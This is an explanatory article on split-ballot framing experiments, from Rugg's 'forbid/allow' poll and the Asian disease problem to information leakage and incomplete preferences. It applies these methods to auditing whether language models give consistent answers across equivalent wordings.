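# Split-ballot framing experiments for auditing the consistency of language models

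## Split-ballot experiments and language models as respondents

A split-ballot experiment tests whether the wording of a question affects the answers. A researcher writes two versions of the question, gives each to a random half of the respondents and compares their answers. Pollsters have used this method since the early 1940s. People who audit language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now use it to test whether a model's judgment depends on a question's wording. Below, an *item* is the underlying question, and a *form* is one exact version of it, including its wording, answer options and layout. A *framing effect* is a difference in answers between forms that should mean the same thing.

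### "Not allow" and "forbid"

The classic case is an experiment that Donald Rugg published in 1941. Half of Rugg's respondents heard the question "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" The other half heard the same sentence with "forbid" in place of "allow". Anyone who says no to the first ought to say yes to the second. Yet 75% of Americans would "not allow" the speeches and only 54% would "forbid" them, as the CBS News pollster Kathy Frankovic recounts in *Forbid Or Allow?*

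*Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) gives lower figures for the same experiment, 62% and 46%. The difference makes sense if the lower figures include people with no opinion in the total and the higher ones leave them out. That would require about 17% of the "allow" group and 15% of the "forbid" group to have had no opinion.

| | "No" to *allow* | "Yes" to *forbid* | Gap |
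|---|---|---|---|
| No-opinion answers left out | 75% | 54% | 21 points |
| No-opinion answers in the total | 62% | 46% | 16 points |

Both ways of counting are fair, as long as the figures being compared come from the same row. The same choice arises with language models because they sometimes decline to answer.

Random assignment lets researchers attribute the gap to the wording rather than to the people. If interviewers had asked "allow" in one city and "forbid" in another, the difference could have come from the cities. Assigning the versions by coin flip gives each half roughly the same mix of ages, parties, temperaments and traits that nobody thought to measure. According to EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from a network of political scientists, what remains is the effect of the version plus some random noise. With 1,000 people in each half, the standard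 error of Rugg's gap would be about 2 points, and the gap is ten times that.

Random assignment shows that a change in wording caused a change in answers, but not that the two wordings mean the same thing. Pew Research Center's *'Good jobs' vs. 'jobs'* describes a 2019 survey in which 60% of one random group said plenty of "jobs" were available locally, and 48% of another said so of "good jobs". The word "good" caused the drop, but this doesn't make the respondents inconsistent, because not every job is a good job. Whether "forbid" and "not allow" also differ in meaning is disputed.

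A second limit matters more when the respondent is a machine. Rugg's 21-point difference is a net figure. Nobody in the experiment answered both forms, so we don't know how many people would have switched answers. If they would all have switched in the same direction, their share is 21%. If some would have switched the other way, it could be as high as 71%, the maximum possible with shares of 75% and 54%.

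### What became of the result

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the forbid/allow comparison in the 1970s and reported it in their 1981 book *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*. Other researchers ran it in West Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. The results have been uneven. Frankovic cites two experiments from the 1989 General Social Survey, a long-running American study. In one, 32% would not allow marriage between black and white people, while 19% would forbid it. In the other, 35% would not allow a speech by an "admitted communist" and 34% would forbid it.

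Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2013), in *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions*, review this literature and find that the occurrence, size and even direction of the effect vary from question to question. They also report a meta-analysis by the Dutch linguist Bregje Holleman, which pooled the experiments and found a large average effect with wide variation around it. Most new forbid/allow experiments should therefore show Rugg's pattern, in very different sizes, and a few should show the reverse.

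In the largest single replication, Klein and colleagues put Rugg's two questions to 36 samples of people in several countries and found a significant effect in the expected direction in 97% of them. They reported a Cohen's *d* of 1.96, compared with 0.65 for Rugg's original; 0.8 is conventionally considered large. But the test statistic behind that number (a chi-square of 3,088.7 on about 6,300 answers) implies a gap of 66 to 70 percentage points between two equal halves of the respondents, which is more than three times Rugg's gap and hard to believe.

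Such a number could come from comparing the share of "yes" answers to each question without reverse-coding one of them. If 85% of people favour free speech whatever the wording, then 85% say yes to "allow" and 15% say yes to "forbid", a gap of 70 points with no framing effect. The data are public, so someone could check whether this happened. Until then, the 1.96 is weak evidence about how large the asymmetry is, and possibly about whether those samples showed it at all. Failing to reverse-code one form of a question would cause the same error in an audit of a language model.

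Rugg's explanation for why people would "not allow" what they won't "forbid", quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, was that "the 'forbid' phrasing makes the implied threat to civil liberties more apparent". On that account, the wording changes what people think about. Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, used two experiments, one on environmental issues and one on ethnic groups, to test whether the two verbs measure different attitudes. Holleman found instead that respondents held similar views under both wordings but translated them differently into the available answers.

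The leading guess about that translation was that "yes, forbid" and "yes, allow" both sound extreme, so people with moderate views answer "no" to either question. *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (Holleman, 2006) reports ten further experiments that only partly supported this explanation. The other part was that answers to an "allow" question have less definite meanings than answers to a "forbid" question, so two people who both say no to "allow" may mean rather different things. A 21-point gap can therefore appear even when the underlying attitude is the same, so a framing effect does not always show that people have changed their minds.

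The most careful international test concerns a different Schuman and Presser experiment, which is easily confused with forbid/allow because it is also about unpopular speech. In 1974 they asked some respondents whether a person who opposes all churches and religion should "be allowed to speak", and others whether such a person should "be allowed the freedom to speak". Support was 65.8% with the first wording and 71.7% with the second.

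Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, repeated this experiment with 23,370 people in 13 samples across 11 countries. They used probability samples, drawn to represent each population, whereas Klein and colleagues had mostly used convenience samples. Adding "the freedom" raised support by 2.8 points in the United States, 3.5 in Canada, 4.1 in the Netherlands, 5.8 in Taiwan, and 4.3 and 8.0 in two German samples. In France, Britain, Iceland, Denmark, Sweden and Norway, the changes ranged from −0.9 to 1.9 points, and none was statistically significant.

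Silber and colleagues attribute the pattern to culture, arguing that the word changes people's answers in countries where people prize freedom. In the eight countries for which they had survey data on how much residents value being free, the effect was larger where residents valued it more. Across all 11 countries, the effect averaged 3.8 points where the national anthem mentions freedom and 0.2 points where it doesn't.

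This explanation may well be right, but it rests on few countries. The first analysis fits three explanatory variables to eight data points. The anthem test puts France, whose national motto begins with liberty, among the countries without freedom. The line between "effect" and "no effect" is also thin, since 1.9 points in Norway counted as no effect and 2.1 points in one of the American samples counted as a replication, on a one-tailed test (which looks for a change in one direction only). Support for the speech was already between 79% and 94% without the extra word, which left little room for it to rise. There is stronger evidence that a framing effect depends on the population as well as the wording, since someone who ran the experiment only in Denmark would have concluded that the word makes no difference.

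### A model as the respondent

Researchers have also run survey experiments on language models. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), for example, uses survey design as its case study. Understanding what happens when someone asks a model a question helps show which parts of the method carry over from human respondents and which don't.

A language model's input is called the *prompt*. It includes the question and any text around it, such as standing instructions from the company that runs the chatbot, which the user may never see. The model uses the prompt to compute a probability for every possible next piece of text, usually a word or part of one. The software then picks one piece at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. This random picking is called *sampling*, and because of it the same prompt can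 produce "yes" one time and "no" the next.

*Temperature* controls how randomly the software picks among candidates. If the model gives candidate $i$ a raw score $z_i$, the software picks it with probability proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$ the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures make the top candidate more likely, and at zero the software always picks it.

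This can make or unmake a framing effect. Take a model that answers with a single word and says "no" with probability 60% on one form and 45% on the other, at temperature 1. The gap is 15 points. At temperature zero it answers "no" every time on the first form and never on the second, and the gap is 100 points. Now let the probabilities be 90% and 60%. At temperature 1 the gap is 30 points, and at zero it vanishes, because "no" leads on both forms. Neither setting is the true one. (Models that write out their reasoning before they answer complicate the arithmetic, since chance enters at every step along the way. Some providers also fix the temperature and don't let the user touch it.)

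Developers build these systems in two stages. The first produces a *base model*, which has learned only to predict text, from an enormous amount of it. Given a survey question, a base model may continue with an answer or with more survey questions, since both occur in documents. In the second stage, *post-training*, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on examples of good replies and on ratings of its own replies. Nearly all chatbot users talk to a post-trained model. A framing effect in its answers could come from patterns in the original text or from post-training, and researchers can't tell which by testing only the post-trained model.

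The biggest practical difference between a language model and a human respondent is memory. Pollsters give the two forms to different groups because a person who has answered one will remember it when answering the other. In a 1948 experiment that Silber and colleagues describe, 37% of Americans said the United States should admit communist reporters, but 73% said so after first being asked whether a communist country should admit American reporters. People notice what they have just said and try to be fair or consistent.

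A model accessed through separate *calls* does not have this problem. A call is a single request, and the model has no memory of earlier requests if the auditor starts a new conversation each time and switches off any feature that stores information between conversations. The auditor can then use "allow" in one call and "forbid" in another without either answer influencing the other. Rugg had to compare two groups of people and rely on random assignment to make them alike. Because the auditor puts both wordings to the same model, each item serves as its own control, and the auditor can see which items changed and in which direction. The share that changed is the *flip rate*, which Rugg's design could only place between 21% and 71%.

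Randomisation is still useful. If all the "allow" calls go out on Monday and all the "forbid" calls on Tuesday, and the provider updates the model overnight, the update will look like a framing effect. Sending the calls in random order spreads any such drift over both forms.

### A thousand calls are not a thousand people

Running a prompt 1,000 times measures how often one model gives each answer to that exact prompt. If 700 runs return "no" and 300 return "yes", the model answers "no" about 70% of the time, with a margin of error of about 3 points. In a poll of 1,000 people, the same split would mean that people disagree with one another, and the sample would support a claim about the millions who weren't interviewed. The model's runs are repeated answers from a single respondent that keeps no memory between them, so they don't show what 70% of any population thinks, how the model would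 answer a different question, or how another model would answer this one.

An auditor usually wants to generalise across questions. Kamoen and colleagues tested thirteen pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "personal" and "impersonal", in twelve split-ballot experiments with about 200 people each. They found a difference between the positive and negative wordings that held across the studies in general for only five of the pairs. Someone who tested a single pair could therefore have concluded either that wording matters or that it doesn't. Similarly, a model that shifts on one famous question about speeches may be steady on the next fifty, and more calls on the famous question won't reveal this. An auditor can calculate how to divide a budget between more questions and more calls per question.

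The quantity that an audit estimates can now have an exact definition. Take a stated set of $J$ items, each in two forms, A and B. Code the answers so that the same judgment gets the same code on both forms, which means that "no" to *allow* goes with "yes" to *forbid*. Let $p_{jA}$ be the probability that the model gives that judgment on item $j$ in form A, and $p_{jB}$ the probability in form B. The average framing effect is

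$$\Delta = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left(p_{jA} - p_{jB}\right)$$

Repeated calls estimate the probabilities for each item, and $\Delta$ averages the differences across items. If half the items shift 30 percentage points in one direction and the other half shift 30 points in the opposite direction, $\Delta$ is zero even though the wording affected every item. The results should therefore include the individual differences as well as the average.

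The definition holds for one model version and one setting, meaning the same temperature, surrounding instructions and amount of reasoning before the answer. The version is easy to get wrong because a provider can replace the model but keep the product's name. If an audit records only the name, the model it tested may no longer be available for a repeat test.

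## When two wordings ask the same question

Coding "no" to *allow* and "yes" to *forbid* as the same judgment assumes that the two questions ask the same thing. Every split-ballot audit makes an assumption of this kind, as one step in an argument:

1. A consistent respondent gives the same answer to equivalent questions.
2. These two forms are equivalent.
3. The respondent answers them differently.
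4. Therefore the respondent is inconsistent.

A split-ballot experiment shows only that the answers to two wordings differ. For a language model, the answer probabilities must differ; two calls that disagree are not enough. To conclude that the model is inconsistent, the auditor also has to argue that the wordings are equivalent and that a consistent respondent would treat them alike. Psychologists have disagreed about both claims for decades, mostly over one experiment.

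### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. The students had to choose between a programme with a certain outcome and one that was a gamble. One group read the outcomes described as lives saved, and the other read them described as deaths.

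| Form | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| "Saved" (152 people) | 200 people will be saved: chosen by 72% | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody: chosen by 28% |
| "Die" (155 people) | 400 people will die: chosen by 22% | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die: chosen by 78% |

With 600 people at risk, saving 200 means that 400 die, and the two gambles are also equivalent. Every option saves 200 people on average. Either the sure option or the gamble can be a reasonable choice, depending on a person's attitude to risk. Tversky and Kahneman objected to people choosing the sure option under one description and the gamble under the other.

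Kahneman and Tversky (1984) describe the principle of *description invariance* in *Choices, Values, and Frames*: if people recognise two versions of a choice as equivalent when they see them together, they should have the same preference when they see them apart. They reported that the framing effect persisted even when the same people answered both versions within a few minutes. Those people found their own answers puzzling, because they wanted to be consistent but still wanted to play safe when the outcomes were described as lives saved and gamble when they were described as lives lost.

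A second experiment shows that such preferences can lead people to choose a worse gamble. Kahneman and Tversky gave 150 people two decisions to make together. In one, 84% preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of winning $1,000. In the other, 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Most people (73%) made both choices, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they turned down together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. When another 86 people saw the two combined gambles side by side, all of them chose the better one.

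The disease result has held up fairly well, though the effect is smaller than in the original study. Klein and colleagues included it in the same 36-sample project that repeated Rugg's questions, and Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, puts their estimate at 53% to 67% of the original effect. Gaines asked 1,000 Americans about COVID policy in the autumn of 2020 and found a gap of only about 5 points, which was not statistically significant. Most other replications from that year found effects at least as large as Klein's.

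The two forms may not be equivalent. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, while the description of the gamble includes both outcomes. One proposal is that people read the phrase as "at least 200 people will be saved", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400 people will die". On that reading, the sure option is better in the first form and worse in the second, so the majority was right both times. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, doubt this because similar effects occur with money, and nobody reads a sure $240 as "at least $240". They also describe a 1995 experiment by Anton Kühberger in which the effect disappeared when the sure option mentioned both the saved and the unsaved.

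DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, tested 81 variants on samples of 906 and 521 people. Mismatched descriptions account for part of the framing effect, but some of it remains even when both forms describe every outcome. An auditor can easily avoid the mismatch by writing "200 will be saved and 400 will not be saved" in one form and "400 will die and 200 will not die" in the other.

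### What a choice of words gives away

Two statements are *logically equivalent* when each is true exactly when the other is. "85% of patients survive at least five years" and "15% of patients die within five years" are logically equivalent, yet people rate a treatment more highly when they read the first. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argued that this difference needn't violate invariance, because logical equivalence is too weak a standard. The wordings must also be *information equivalent*, meaning that the respondent can infer nothing relevant to the answer from the speaker's choice between them.

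Suppose doctors tend to talk about survival when a treatment is better than the usual one, and about deaths when it is worse. Then a patient who hears "15% die" has learned something that the percentage doesn't contain. In symbols, let $C$ be the fact that the treatment is better than usual. If

$$P(\text{says "survive"} \mid C) > P(\text{says "survive"} \mid \text{not } C)$$

then it follows from Bayes' theorem that

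$$P(C \mid \text{says "survive"}) > P(C \mid \text{says "die"}).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors say "survive" 80% of the time for treatments that are better than usual and 50% of the time for worse ones, and that a patient starts out thinking both equally likely. The chance that the treatment is better than usual is 62% after the patient hears "85% survive" and 29% after "15% die", so a patient who likes the treatment more in the first case is reasoning well.

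Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, accept that if two statements are logically equivalent, anything that follows from one follows from the other. But they point out that the patient also learns which statement the doctor made, and "the doctor said 85% survive" is not logically equivalent to "the doctor said 15% die."

Speakers tend to mention whatever is more common than they expected. Sher and McKenzie had participants roll a die six times and describe the result. Some dice had one black side and five white, others had the reverse, and the experimenters had secretly weighted some of them. When black and white came up three times each, 83% of participants reported the number of blacks if the die had one black side, compared with 36% if it had five. Listeners also respond to this pattern. When asked to hand over "a half-empty cup", they were more likely to choose the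 one that had started out full.

The best evidence that such inferences cause framing effects comes from a 2017 basketball study that McKenzie and colleagues recount. One group rated a player who "made 40% of shots" as more valuable than one who "missed 60%". A second group guessed how well a typical player shoots, and guessed lower after reading "made" than after reading "missed". A third group saw the complete record (40% made, 60% missed) together with a guess from someone in the second group. Their ratings shifted in the same direction as the first group's, although they had all read both descriptions of the player. In another experiment, people who knew basketball well, and so had less need to guess, showed a much smaller effect, but they were as susceptible as anyone else to framing on a medical question.

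In a split-ballot experiment, the experimenter chooses the wording at random, so it carries no information, but the respondent doesn't know that. A language model has learned from text whose writers chose their words for reasons, so it could easily have learned to draw inferences from word choice. An auditor who finds that a model prefers a treatment described as "85% survive" to one described as "15% die" may have found a sensible inference applied where it is useless.

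Information leakage doesn't explain everything, though. In the disease problem, both options are described in the same frame, so it isn't obvious why the word "saved" would lead people to think the sure one is better. Sher and McKenzie asked people who had read full descriptions of the options to describe them for a committee. Of those who preferred the sure option, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. This is some evidence of leakage, but most people described the gamble using both "saved" and "die", while each version of the original problem uses only one of these words. McKenzie and colleagues still regard the question as open.

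### When one detail suggests others

Political scientists use "information equivalence" in a related sense, for experiments in which the researcher changes a fact on purpose. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, describe a survey about attacking a country that is developing nuclear weapons. To learn how the country's form of government affects support for an attack, the researcher tells half the respondents that it is "a democracy" and half that it is "not a democracy". But people who read "a democracy" are also more likely to picture a country in Europe, and perhaps one that trades with their own, so any of these differences could explain a drop in support.

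Two forms are information equivalent in this sense when respondents' beliefs about everything except the changed fact are the same under both. Equivalence fails when respondents infer other facts from the changed one, as they would whoever was speaking. Audits that change the nationality or occupation of a character in a dilemma to test a language model have this problem. Dafoe and colleagues reviewed scenario-based survey experiments and found that only 14% showed any awareness of it.

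They tried three remedies. Asking respondents to consider the scenario in the abstract didn't work. Specifying background details worked, but only for those details and others closely tied to them. Writing a scenario in which chance decides whether the country is a democracy tended to reduce the problem for all background details, though it raised other difficulties. They also recommend running *placebo tests* by asking respondents about something the change should not affect, such as the country's location. If the two groups give different answers, the forms are not information equivalent.

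Researchers also distinguish two kinds of framing. *Equivalence framing* presents the same facts in different words, such as survival and mortality rates. *Emphasis framing* draws attention to different considerations, as when two surveys concern the same bill but one asks about spending on national security and the other about the loss of civil liberties. Emphasis framing can show how easily a chatbot is swayed, which is useful to know. A different answer doesn't by itself show inconsistency, though, because a person may reasonably answer differently after being reminded of a different consideration.

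### Respondents with no settled preference

McKenzie and colleagues argue that even if the two forms are equivalent in every relevant way, a rational respondent could answer them differently, because rational preferences can be incomplete.

Standard decision theory assumes that a person choosing between two options either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If they are exactly indifferent, the slightest improvement to one option should settle the choice. Many real choices can't be settled by such a small improvement. Someone may value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20, with no precise price at which buying it becomes a mistake. Jean-Paul Sartre wrote about a student torn between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying with his mother, and a slightly better posting would hardly have settled his choice.

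In a numerical example from McKenzie and colleagues, you rate options on two qualities and consider the first between two and three times as important as the second. An option scoring (5, 5) beats one scoring (4, 6), because a point gained on the second quality doesn't make up for a point lost on the first. But your values don't rank (5, 5) against (4, 7.5). The 2.5 extra points on the second quality more than make up for the lost point if the first quality is twice as important, but not if it is three times as important, and no single weight is the correct one. If one wording leads you to choose (5, 5) and another leads you to choose (4, 7.5), neither choice goes against your values.

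Kahneman and Tversky could answer that their respondents wanted to be consistent, but the evidence for this is weaker than its fame suggests. McKenzie and colleagues note that Kahneman and Tversky reported no data on it. They also cite a 1993 study by Deborah Frisch, in which between 47% and 69% of the people who showed the effect said afterwards that the two versions deserved the same answer. In McKenzie and colleagues' own disease experiment, 71% took the sure option in the "saved" form and 55% in the "die" form. Those who had switched rated switching as fairly reasonable, at 1.3 on a scale from −3 to 3, and reading arguments for and against invariance barely changed anyone's view. These figures leave out the 47% of participants who failed a comprehension question, and McKenzie and colleagues mention that another study using a different approach got rather different results.

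The $10 loss is a harder problem for them. They concede that two choices that are harmless separately can be a mistake together, but they doubt that this happens much outside the laboratory, partly because people who have made one arbitrary choice tend to stick to it later. A language model can't do that across separate calls. A company that sends a model thousands of related decisions, one call at a time, could end up with the kind of combination that all 86 people rejected.

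Different answers to equivalent forms show that the wording settled the choice, which a user asking for advice would want to know. But if the model's preferences are incomplete, they don't show that either answer was wrong. This defence works best when the form forces a choice. If a model calls one programme *clearly* better on the first form and the other *clearly* better on the second, it has expressed two firm preferences that conflict, so a lack of preference doesn't excuse the inconsistency.

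Another flaw in the disease problem is that both options have the same expected number of survivors, so someone who cares only about that number is indifferent and may choose either. Changing the sure option to 201 saved and 399 dead breaks the tie. A respondent whose choice still changes with the wording wasn't just indifferent, but may have an incomplete preference.

### From reversed options to "amnesty"

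Pairs of forms vary a good deal in how close they come to asking the same question.

| Pair | Logically equivalent? | Information equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
| Same options in reverse order | Yes | Nearly, in a neutral list |
| Approve / oppose | Only with a neutral answer available | Doubtful |
| 85% survive / 15% die | Yes | No, unless both forms give the usual rate |
| Forbid / not allow | Disputed | Doubtful |
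| "Amnesty" / "path to citizenship" | No | No |

Two questions that differ only in the order of their options, such as "a park or a library" and "a library or a park", are about as close as different wordings can get. Reversing a comparison is riskier because the group named second becomes the standard, even though the logical content is the same. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, had 597 Americans read a report saying either that girls do just as well as boys at maths or that boys do just as well as girls. Participants then had to say which group was naturally more skilled. Among those who didn't cite these sentences as an influence, 77% chose boys when boys were the standard and 35% when girls were. Among those who did cite them, the figures were 51% and 29%.

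Someone with no view on a policy can truthfully answer "no" to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?", so a "no" to one doesn't imply a "yes" to the other. Offering "approve", "oppose" and "neither" as answers on both forms fixes this.

There is a similar gap between "forbid" and "not allow". A person might think that the government shouldn't officially allow speeches against democracy and shouldn't pass a law against them either. These views can be consistent because "allow" can sound like approval, though a lawyer may object that the law allows whatever it doesn't forbid. Holleman found that people hold similar views under both verbs, which makes the pair useful for studying how views turn into answers, but it is a poor choice for proving that anyone's views are inconsistent.

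The last pair comes from *How you word a poll question can have a large impact* (Morris, 2026), which reported a survey of 1,035 American adults in March. One question asked about an "amnesty program" giving legal status to immigrants who had come in illegally, and 45% were in favour. Another asked about a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants, and 76% were in favour. Morris describes this as "a 60-point swing driven entirely by question wording". The 60 points are the change in net support (those in favour minus those opposed), from −2 to +58, while support itself rose by 31 points.

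The second question also described a different policy. It covered only immigrants who had lived in the country for at least ten years, paid taxes and passed a background check. Someone could consistently favour that and oppose a general amnesty. Polls collected in Stanford Public Pulse's *Pathways to Citizenship* suggest that the conditions matter. Support for a path to citizenship with no conditions ranges from 53% to 68%, while two polls of registered voters that specified many years of residence and a background check found 74% and 79%, in line with Morris's 76%. The comparison is rough because the polls differ in date and population, and one 2023 survey found almost identical support for a pathway for everyone (65%) and for legal status limited to people who had jobs, had paid taxes and had no felonies (64%). Even so, the whole 31-point difference can't be attributed to the word "amnesty".

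The poll also wasn't a clean split ballot, because Morris gave each respondent one or two versions of each broad policy question, separated by unrelated items so that people wouldn't notice the pairing. Some people therefore answered both versions, and Morris reports that 51% of adults contradict themselves on immigration. Any count of contradictions that includes people who support the conditional path and oppose the amnesty is too high.

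### Admitting a pair to an audit

An auditor can check a proposed pair before using it, in roughly this order.

1. **Look for an honest person who would answer the forms differently.** Write out what each possible answer commits the respondent to, then try to invent someone whose views fit a different answer on each form. The person with no opinion rules out a bare approve/oppose pair, and the supporter of conditional legalisation rules out the amnesty pair. If rewriting the forms doesn't get rid of such people, the pair is emphasis framing.

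2. **Find out when speakers choose each wording.** As Sher and McKenzie's encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* explains, inspection is usually enough to establish logical equivalence, but information equivalence calls for evidence about how people talk. Give some people, or the model itself, the full facts of a case and ask them to choose a wording. Vary the background, for example by making the treatment better or worse than the usual one. If their choices follow the background, the wording gives something away.

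3. **Run a placebo test.** Show the model each form and, in place of the main question, ask about something the wording shouldn't affect, such as the survival rate under the usual treatment. Use separate calls so that this question can't influence the judgment itself. If the answers differ, state the missing fact in both forms and test again. A placebo test with twenty calls will pass almost anything, so it needs to be large enough to detect a difference that matters.

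4. **Show both forms together.** In another separate call, ask whether the difference between them justifies different answers. Kahneman later adopted this standard, leaving it to the decision maker to judge what counts as the same problem. A model that calls the forms equivalent and still answers them differently has failed a test it accepts. This is weaker evidence for famous examples, because the model may be repeating what textbooks say about them.

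5. **Allow "neither is better" as an answer.** Otherwise the audit will count forced choices between options that the model doesn't rank as changes of mind.

Pairs that fail the first check can still be used to study how easily a model is swayed, but their flips should not count toward the flip rate. Pairs that fail only the placebo test should be reported separately, because a model that infers from a doctor's wording what a careful patient would infer is not contradicting itself.

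## Wording effects found in language models

In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Lindia Tjuatja and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University made the first large attempt to run split-ballot experiments on language models. The models they tested in 2023 are long out of date, but the study's design is still worth knowing because later studies follow much the same plan and run into the same problems.

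### Survey questions put to the models of 2023

The team took opinion questions from Pew's American Trends Panel and rewrote them in five ways that change people's answers. They reworded neutral questions to encourage agreement, replaced words of approval with "forbid", reversed the order of the options, added a "don't know" option, and added or removed a middle option. As a baseline, they also made three changes that don't affect people's answers, all typos or scrambled letters. This gave 2,578 pairs of forms. Nine models each answered every form 50 times at temperature 1 by choosing a lettered option.

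No model showed the human pattern on all five biases, and misspellings significantly changed every model's answers. The largest base model in Meta's Llama 2 series came closest, scoring in the human direction on every bias except forbid/allow.

The table shows the results for the 40 forbid/allow questions when the team changed the verb and when they scrambled the letters inside words. The verb columns give the percentage of "no" answers to the permissive form minus the percentage of "yes" answers to the "forbid" form, so Rugg's respondents would score +21. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

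| Llama 2 size | Verb changed: base | Verb changed: post-trained | Letters scrambled: base | Letters scrambled: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −60 | −7 | −10 | −25 |
| 13 | −55 | −7 | −6 | −23 |
| 70 | −42 | +4 | +2 | −16 |

The post-trained models' answers changed less than the base models' when the verb changed, but more when the spelling did. The published version of the paper limits this contrast to the Llama 2 models. Even there, the verb may have had little to do with the base models' large negative scores. A model that answered "yes" to everything would score −100, so those scores could come from a tendency to choose "yes" or the letter A.

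Only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, showed a significant gap in Rugg's direction, at +25. Its opinions could still be consistent, because the paired questions are not close in meaning. None of the seven sample pairs printed in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* contains the word "allow". In one pair, one question asks whether it is good for American colleges to accept international students, and the other asks whether colleges should be forbidden from accepting them. Someone who doubts that it is good but doesn't want a ban would answer "no" to both, which the scoring counts as Rugg's asymmetry. In another pair, as printed, one question is about advertisers watching how people react to public displays, and the other is about companies tracking their employees' attendance.

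The agreement pairs have a different flaw. On one form, respondents say whether the United States is more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak. The other form begins "Wouldn't you agree that" it is more united, and offers "yes" and "no". A respondent who thinks nothing has changed must pick a side on the first form but can honestly answer "no" on the second. The phrase "wouldn't you agree" also reveals what the asker thinks. The nine models' scores on these pairs, which ranged from −12 to +19 points, are better evidence of how readily each model goes along with a hint than of whether it gives equivalent questions the same answer.

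### Large shifts from forms that differ in meaning

Adding "not" to a sentence looks like a cleaner test than changing a verb. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, put 14 ethical dilemmas to 23 models in four forms, with 30 calls per form, and collected 39,975 usable decisions. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just done a job for a business that would be easy to rob. The model had to agree or disagree with one of these proposals:

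| Proposal | Answer scored as endorsing the robbery |
|---|---|
| "They should rob the store to pay for the surgery." | Agree |
| "They should not rob the store to pay for the surgery." | Disagree |
| "They should save their daughter even if it means they must rob the store." | Agree |
| "They should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store." | Disagree |

Across all 14 dilemmas, the share of answers scored as endorsing the action was as follows:

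| Form | Small open models | US commercial models | Chinese commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should | 29% | 25% | 31% |
| Should not | 80% | 40% | 27% |
| Even if | 46% | 34% | 34% |
| Not if | 97% | 61% | 49% |

For each model and dilemma, Elkins and Chun also calculated the difference between the highest and lowest of the four endorsement rates. This difference averaged 52 points overall; it was 81 for the small open models and 36 for each commercial group.

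These numbers are large, but the scoring inflates them. "Should" and "should not" can both be false. Someone who considers an act permissible but not required disagrees with both sentences, and the scoring counts the second disagreement as an endorsement. The problem is worse with the "not if" form, because a respondent who disagrees that the parents should not save their daughter may only be refusing to abandon the girl, without wanting anyone robbed. The overall score depends heavily on this form because it uses the most extreme of the four.

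Elkins and Chun (2026) concede both points in a second paper on 16 models, *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, and check the scoring by hand. Two annotators read 198 responses. The automatic scoring counted 102 of them as endorsements, but 39 of those did not endorse the action, and 25 of the 39 opposed it. By the human coding, endorsement fell from 34% on "should" to 26% on "should not", whereas by the automatic scoring, averaged over the 16 models, it rose from about 28% to just over 40%. The human sample is small and drawn mostly from the negated forms, so the 34% is rough. Still, the two scoring methods should agree on the direction of the effect.

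In the second paper, the small models agreed with "should" proposals 24% of the time and with "should not" proposals 23% of the time, so they rejected about three-quarters of the proposals under either wording. They could have done this because they tend to answer "disagree" or because they ignore the word "not". Either tendency would make them poor advisers, but it wouldn't mean that they favour robbery.

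The largest single shift comes from a vote on survival. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models two descriptions of a vote between options A and B:

| | "You" form | "Everyone" form |
|---|---|---|
| Who votes | "every living human" | "people" |
| Choosing A | "you will survive" | No explicit promise |
| Choosing B when B loses | "you will die" | "those who chose Option B will die" |
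| B wins | Not mentioned | "everyone will survive" |

Each model answered each form 20 times at a temperature of 0.1. The models chose B in 4.3% of calls on the "you" form and 68.8% on the "everyone" form. Ten of the 11 model families shifted significantly, and the exception, DeepSeek, went from 25% to 35%.

A respondent who cares about other people and thinks about how they will vote could switch answers between the two forms without contradiction. Wang and Zhang call the forms logically equivalent, and they nearly are if the reader fills in the outcomes that each leaves out. (The "everyone" form also doesn't cover an exact tie.) But the best choice depends on what other people will do, and the wording is evidence about that. If everyone has read the "you" form, few people will choose B, and those who do will die. If everyone has read the "everyone" form, B may well win, and choosing it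 helps to save anyone else who does. The models' answers support this, since B would have lost badly among them on the "you" form and won comfortably on the "everyone" form.

The experiment shows that a description can determine what a model does, which matters to anyone running many copies of a model that can't communicate with each other. Several phrases changed at once, so the experiment can't show which one caused the 64.5-point shift, and that shift comes from a single item.

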